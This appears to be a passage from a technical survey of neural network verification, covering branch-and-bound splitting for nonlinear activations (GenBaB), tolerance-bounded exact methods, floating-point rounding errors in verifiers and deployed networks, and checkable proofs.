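*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024; TACAS 2025) introduced GenBaB, which extends α,β-CROWN from ReLU splitting to general nonlinear functions. GenBaB uses the usual branch-and-bound loop, but each split divides a neuron's interval [l, u] at a point p, creating one subproblem where the neuron's value lies in [l, p] and another where it lies in [p, u].

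For a ReLU, the obvious point to split at is 0. For a curved function, GenBaB looks for the point p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of p. For sine on [−2, 3], this gives 1.52, far from the midpoint of 0.5. GenBaB computes these points in advance for a grid of intervals within [−5, 5] and stores them in a table. During verification it looks up the nearest stored interval, and it uses the midpoint if the table gives no valid point. Building the table took one to two minutes for the simple activations and about 13 minutes for LSTMs and transformers, but this is needed only once per model.

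Trying every possible neuron with a full bound computation would take too long, so GenBaB estimates the results:

1. It recomputes the lines only for the functions that directly use the neuron's value, once for each half of the interval.
2. This turns the bound on the output into a linear function of that value.
3. It replaces the value with a linear function of the network's input, stored during the first bound computation, and takes the worst case over the input box.

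The shortcut in step 3 skips all the layers in between. BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, stops before this step and discards the linear term, so its estimate is cruder.

Splitting a value rather than a function also works when several functions share that value. In an LSTM, the memory value feeds both a tanh and a product, so one split tightens the relaxations of both. GenBaB adds the areas of both relaxations when it chooses where to split.

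GenBaB bounds each part using bound propagation with multipliers for the split constraints, as in β-CROWN. It updates the interval of the neuron it has just split but doesn't recompute the others. For products, it uses a weighted average of two valid planes for each of the lower and upper bounds, and optimises the weights. It stops when every part is certified or time runs out.

Shi and colleagues don't prove that this procedure is complete. The h² estimate would imply completeness for positive margins if every neuron's interval eventually became small and the multipliers were optimal. In that case, GenBaB wouldn't need to recompute the other intervals, because the splits themselves would shrink them. But GenBaB chooses neurons by estimated improvement, which doesn't guarantee that it will keep splitting every neuron, and its gradient steps only approach the optimal multipliers. A timeout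 therefore doesn't show whether more time would have produced a proof.

### What GenBaB certified

The main tests used CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 1/255, a 300-second limit and one GTX 1080 Ti graphics processor. Shi and colleagues removed images that plain bound propagation could certify or for which an attack succeeded, and kept 100 for each network. In the table, 4×100 means four layers of 100 neurons. "Basic splitting" chooses neurons with a generalised BaBSR rule and splits them at midpoints, and the next column changes only the rule for choosing neurons.

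| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | New neuron rule | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine 4×200 | 2 | 8 | 34 | 35 |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
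| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU 4×200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing better neurons to split. On the smallest sine network, basic splitting certified 9 images and the new rule certified 56, given the same time and relaxation. Optimising the splitting points helped most with GELU, where it added 3 to 8 images, and added at most one on the sigmoid and tanh networks. Because the images were filtered, these counts don't show what share of ordinary test images can be certified.

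The gains can also be very small at a larger radius. At 8/255, GenBaB raised the number of verified instances from 2 to 22 on a 4×100 sine network, but only from 34 to 35 on a GELU network.

Shi and colleagues tested eight sigmoid and tanh networks on the first 100 MNIST images. Splitting increased the number of images certified on six of the networks. The largest increase was on a 6×100 sigmoid network, from 62 to 71, where attacks showed that at most 93 could be certified. On a 9×100 sigmoid network, the number stayed at 62, with an upper limit of 92. They suggest that the initial bounds were too loose there because the network had no robust training. VeriNet, an earlier verifier that splits sigmoid neurons but relies on linear programs, certified 56 images on that network. Another published method had reported 96, which cannot be right because attacks had found adversarial examples for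 eight of the 100 images.

The next table covers other architectures. The specialised verifier is PROVER for the LSTMs and DeepT for the vision transformers. ML4ACOPF is a benchmark of 23 queries about a network that plans the operation of power plants. One of the queries has a counterexample.

| Model | Specialised verifier | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
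| LSTM, MNIST | 63 | 82 | – | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 32 neurons | 8 | 16 | – | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 64 neurons | 3 | 9 | – | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| ML4ACOPF | – | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

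The transformers show the largest improvement, but almost all of it comes from splitting their ReLUs. Also splitting products, exponentials and other curved functions added only one or two images. On the LSTMs, which have no ReLUs, splitting added only two to five images and left most of the CIFAR-10 queries undecided. The feedforward networks therefore provide the best evidence that splitting curved functions works.

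### Methods with a stated tolerance

Two methods from 2026 come with explicit error formulas. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, replace each activation with two step functions, one below the curve and one above. Binary variables select the step, so that special hardware for binary optimisation can search over them. If no step is wider than Δ, the upper and lower bounds on f* are each within CΔ of it, where

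C = 2 Σₗ Mₗ × (product of Mᵣ‖Wᵣ‖ over all later layers r).

Here Mₗ is the steepest slope of the activation in layer l, and ‖Wᵣ‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights into one neuron of layer r. The formula covers any activation whose slope is bounded on bounded intervals. The method first rewrites an activation that both rises and falls, such as GELU, as the difference of two nondecreasing functions.

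Li and colleagues' theorem implies that the verifier always reaches a decision once Δ is below |f*|/C, because both bounds then have the same sign as f*. They conclude this only for Δ below |f*|/(2C).

The constant C grows quickly with depth. With three layers, slopes of at most 1 and ‖Wᵣ‖ = 10, C is 2(100 + 10 + 1) = 222. For a margin of 0.1, a neuron whose input covers an interval of length 4 then needs about 8,900 steps. A binary code reduces this to 14 variables for each of the two step functions, but the search still has to cover their combinations. Steps also converge more slowly than chords. For tanh, reaching an error of 0.001 on the same interval takes up to 4,000 steps, compared with 40 chords.

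The guarantee assumes that the solver finds the true optimum, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that heuristic solvers may not. If the solver misses the highest relaxed output, the value it returns can be below f*, and an unsafe network may then appear to be certified as safe.

In *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) replace each activation with a chain of chords and add a variable for the remaining error, which is at most eᵢ at neuron i. A mixed-integer solver can handle the resulting network because each chain is a sum of ReLUs. They prove that replacing the activations changes the output by at most Σ Sᵢeᵢ, where the sensitivity Sᵢ depends on the weights and slopes after the neuron. The error variables can change the output by up to the same amount again, so the solver's optimum lies between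 f* and f* + 2Σ Sᵢeᵢ. With enough chords, the optimum is within any given tolerance of f*.

Their main contribution is a method for deciding where the pieces go. For each neuron, dynamic programming finds the best breakpoints for every number of pieces. A second optimisation then divides a fixed total number of pieces among the neurons to minimise Σ Sᵢeᵢ. They tested this on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a separate activation curve for each connection. The networks had 20 to 22,000 parameters, and the output ranges were consistently narrower than when every neuron got the same number of pieces.

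In these experiments, Schwartz and colleagues measured each eᵢ at 1,000 grid points and left out the correction for error between the points, which they considered negligible. For a curve like tanh on an interval of length 4, the chord formula gives a correction of about 0.0000015, which supports their judgment. Without the correction, however, the computed ranges are not strictly proven.

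## Rounding errors in exact verification

The exactness results so far concern networks that compute with real numbers. Deployed networks and most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. The value f* of the real-number network can therefore differ from the worst output of the deployed program, and the number a solver returns can differ from both.

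Errors enter in three places. The solver stops within a tolerance of the right answer, the verifier rounds its own calculations, and the deployed program may add numbers in a different order, use a different precision or run on different hardware than the verifier assumed.

### A sum that depends on its order

Floating-point addition is not associative, as Tsao and Talbot point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* with the sum 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3. Suppose a neuron adds these three contributions and then a bias of −0.6, and the task is to prove that its output is at most 0. A computer stores all four numbers slightly inaccurately, which gives four versions of the answer:

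| Calculation | Output | At most 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals as written, exact arithmetic | 0 | yes |
| Stored numbers, exact arithmetic | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | no |
| 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | no |
| 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.2 and 0.3 first | 0 | yes |

An exact verifier that reads the stored numbers would correctly report a violation, but a program that adds 0.2 and 0.3 first would never show it. With a margin of 10⁻⁶, all four calculations would agree.

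### Tolerances in the solver

Linear programming solvers usually accept a point that violates a constraint by a small amount, such as 10⁻⁶. In the max network, the cut z ≤ 1 − x₂ limits the output to 1, but with this tolerance the solver may return 1.000001. This bound is still valid, because the tolerance only enlarges the feasible set, but it is no longer exact. If the solver instead stops early at a feasible point whose value is 10⁻⁶ below the optimum, it returns 0.999999, which is below f* and therefore not a valid upper bound.

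In mixed-integer programs, the tolerance also applies to the binary variables δ that turn neurons on and off. If a solver accepts δ = 10⁻⁵ as zero, the constraint z ≤ uδ with upper bound u = 1,000 lets a neuron that should be off output 0.01. Tighter neuron intervals reduce this error because they lower u.

Tsao and Talbot compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that several verifiers use, with IBEX, which returns small intervals guaranteed to contain a solution. On a system of six trigonometric equations, three of Gurobi's six values lay outside IBEX's intervals, by up to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. These errors are far below the usual tolerances and the system involved no neural network, so the test only confirms that Gurobi's answers are approximate.

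### Rounding inside the verifier

α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and several other verifiers assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations, according to Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Tsao and Talbot looked for wrong answers on nine of the competition networks built from 3-SAT formulas. They switched off the counterexample searches that normally run first, so that only the bounding and splitting remained. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN then declared two unsafe networks safe. The verifier PyRAT made the same two errors on a graphics processor.

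Tsao and Talbot attribute such errors to rounding. But they report no runs at higher precision, so a software bug or an unsuitable setting could also be the cause. α,β-CROWN gave no wrong answers on this benchmark in 2025 with its competition settings.

A verifier can keep its bounds valid by outward rounding, which rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. For the neuron above, if the verifier adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, it gets the interval from 0 to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, which contains the exact value of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. This makes the bound on f* valid but not exact, because the interval has nonzero width.

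Outward rounding can also be slow. PyRAT rounds outward on a CPU, where it has to keep switching the processor's rounding mode, and in this setting it decided only one of the nine networks within five minutes. Its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which offers no control over rounding. Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, rounds outward on GPUs. It found counterexamples for two networks and timed out on the other seven.

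### The deployed program

A valid bound on the real-number network may not hold for the deployed program. 32-bit floating-point numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so the next one after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. A 32-bit program that computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right therefore gets 0. A 64-bit verifier gets exactly 1, with or without outward rounding.

The order of operations may not be fixed. *TAO* (2025) notes that results vary with scheduling, the merging of operations and the order in which the hardware adds partial sums. Software can force reproducible results, but it is slower and takes more engineering effort.

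Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that verifiers that neglect rounding can wrongly certify networks. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) extended the criticism to verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, they prove that interval analysis and its variants can correctly bound a network's real-number output without bounding what the deployed program returns. They also tested several well-known verification methods on networks with hidden behaviour, and the networks misled all of them. Murray describes this behaviour as dependent on the execution environment, such as the summation order or the precision.

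Szász and colleagues built their networks to cause failures, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks fail. Murray's experiments give some idea. They use a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and multiplies a Lipschitz constant by the allowed change in the input. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray searched for certified inputs with a nearby input that the deployed network classifies differently. Such pairs exist, but only at tiny distances:

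| Precision of the network | Distances at which pairs were found |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At the radii normally used for these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the 32-bit networks exposed no wrong certificates on the test images. Murray then altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors, reducing accuracy by less than two percentage points. After this change, the same attack refuted 24 certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and 370 on CIFAR-10. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for ordinary 32-bit networks with a comfortable margin, but a serious one when the weights come from an untrusted source.

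Exact verification is more vulnerable to rounding errors than this certifier, whose Lipschitz bound usually overestimates the worst case and so leaves some room for them. With an exact bound, the only room is the margin between the worst-case value and the threshold it must not cross.

The 2026 verification competition changed its rules because earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. One tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the input must now satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the threshold by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. The verdict in borderline cases still depends on the chosen environment.

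### Safety margins

Suppose the deployed output differs from the real-number output by at most D for every allowed input. Proving that f* ≤ −D then certifies the deployed program. For a sum of n products wᵢxᵢ, a standard estimate of the rounding error is

n u (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. The estimate leaves out smaller terms and assumes that nu is well below 1, but it holds for every order of addition. For an image with 3,072 input values, nu is about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.5 in 16-bit arithmetic, where the guarantee breaks down.

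Murray follows these errors through the layers and adds the total to the certifier's threshold. A variant for use before deployment reduces this allowance by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring part of the error. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for 32-bit networks:

| Network | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case allowance | Measured allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
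| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

Many certificates are lost on CIFAR-10 mainly because the inputs are large compared with the allowed change, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Rounding would not necessarily change the classification of every image that lost its certificate. Allowing for rounding errors removed no certificates for 64-bit networks and all of them for 16-bit networks.

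Accounting for rounding can reduce verified accuracy more in verifiers that relax each neuron. Murray also tested GPUPoly, which adds a rounding allowance for every product in its analysis. Even in a setting that undercounts 32-bit rounding, GPUPoly kept 99.6% of its verified accuracy on MNIST but only 1.3% to 70% on the other four image networks, because the allowances compound from layer to layer.

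A safety margin gives a valid bound on the deployed program's output, but to find the exact worst output, the verifier has to model every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. The best configuration without wrong answers solved 162. Another solved 371 but gave 121 wrong answers.

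Networks that use only integers are easier to model, because the order of additions doesn't matter as long as no sum overflows. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode the bit-level behaviour of such networks as a mixed-integer program. Solving it exactly would give the deployed program's true worst case, but the solver's tolerance is still a source of error.

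### Exact arithmetic

Every stored weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. A verifier that computes with fractions can therefore solve the linear programs for a ReLU network without rounding, and splitting on all unstable neurons then gives the exact f* of the real-number network. Fractions can't represent the bound from every relaxation exactly. The semidefinite bound for the max network is (1 + √2)/2, which is irrational, and smooth activations also produce irrational values.

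Arithmetic with exact fractions is slow because the numerators and denominators grow with each multiplication. Murray's certifier needs an upper bound on how much each layer can stretch a vector. For the CIFAR-10 network, computing these bounds with exact fractions takes tens of hours. A 64-bit calculation that tracks its own rounding error takes 19.5 seconds, and on the three image networks its results match the exact ones to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The faster method's bounds are slightly looser but still valid.

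### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also search in fast floating-point arithmetic and then have a simpler program check the result exactly. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes the certificates this requires. To prove a linear bound, the verifier supplies nonnegative multipliers that combine known inequalities into that bound. To prove that a part is empty, it supplies multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction, as when adding x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ −0.5 gives 0 ≤ −0.5.

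A very short proof shows that the max network's output, x₂ + z, is at most 1. When the neuron is on, adding z ≤ x₁ − x₂ and x₁ ≤ 1 gives x₂ + z ≤ 1. When it is off, adding z ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives the same bound. The proof works even though the margin is zero. The input (1, 1) gives an output of exactly 1, so f* = 1.

A checked proof guarantees that an upper bound is valid despite rounding errors. If an input also attains that bound in exact arithmetic, the bound is the exact worst-case value. For ReLU networks with rational weights and input constraints, such a proof and input always exist. However, a proof that uses rounded multipliers may fail the check, especially when the margin is small. Gokavarapu gives worked examples but no measurements on trained networks.

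*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proofs to Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with neuron splitting. Each proof is a tree that records every split, with multipliers at each leaf to show that it contains no counterexample. On 113 safe queries about aircraft collision avoidance, producing proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average. Of more than 1.46 million leaves, 77 failed the check. An independent solver then proved each of these leaves safe in under 20 seconds, so the verdicts were right despite the incorrect multipliers. The proofs did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, and the experiments left out the bound-tightening steps that could not yet produce proofs.

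Large proofs can fill the computer's memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) traces which intermediate results each leaf uses and deletes the rest. It also deletes a result if the contradiction still holds without it. For instance, if the multipliers give an upper limit of −2 on a quantity that must be zero, the verifier can delete a result that lowered this limit by 1.

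The table compares Marabou's original proofs with those from their best-performing method. Proof size is the number of sets of multipliers, and all figures are averages per query.

| Benchmark | Proof size | Verification time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 s | 66 → 8 s |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 s | 14 → 3 s |
| CORA | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 s | 1,633 → 365 s |
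| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,063 | 14.7 → 15.9 s | 5.9 → 1.0 s |

On these benchmarks, verification took 8% to 20% longer than a baseline that already produced proofs, so the increase doesn't include the time needed to produce them. The memory saved can outweigh the extra time. On ACAS Xu, the original method decided 123 of 180 queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. Deleting only the unused results avoided every memory failure and raised the number decided to 151.

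Proofs can also speed up the search. *PICID* (2025) uses them to identify the splits that caused a contradiction, so the verifier can avoid the same combination elsewhere. This resembles the inferred cuts in BICCOS.

The fastest verifiers are harder to check because they rely on bound propagation and many specialised steps. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for the proof assistant Lean, treats such tools as untrusted and checks the bounds or certificates they export. A version of α,β-CROWN's full optimisation and search inside Lean is still in development.
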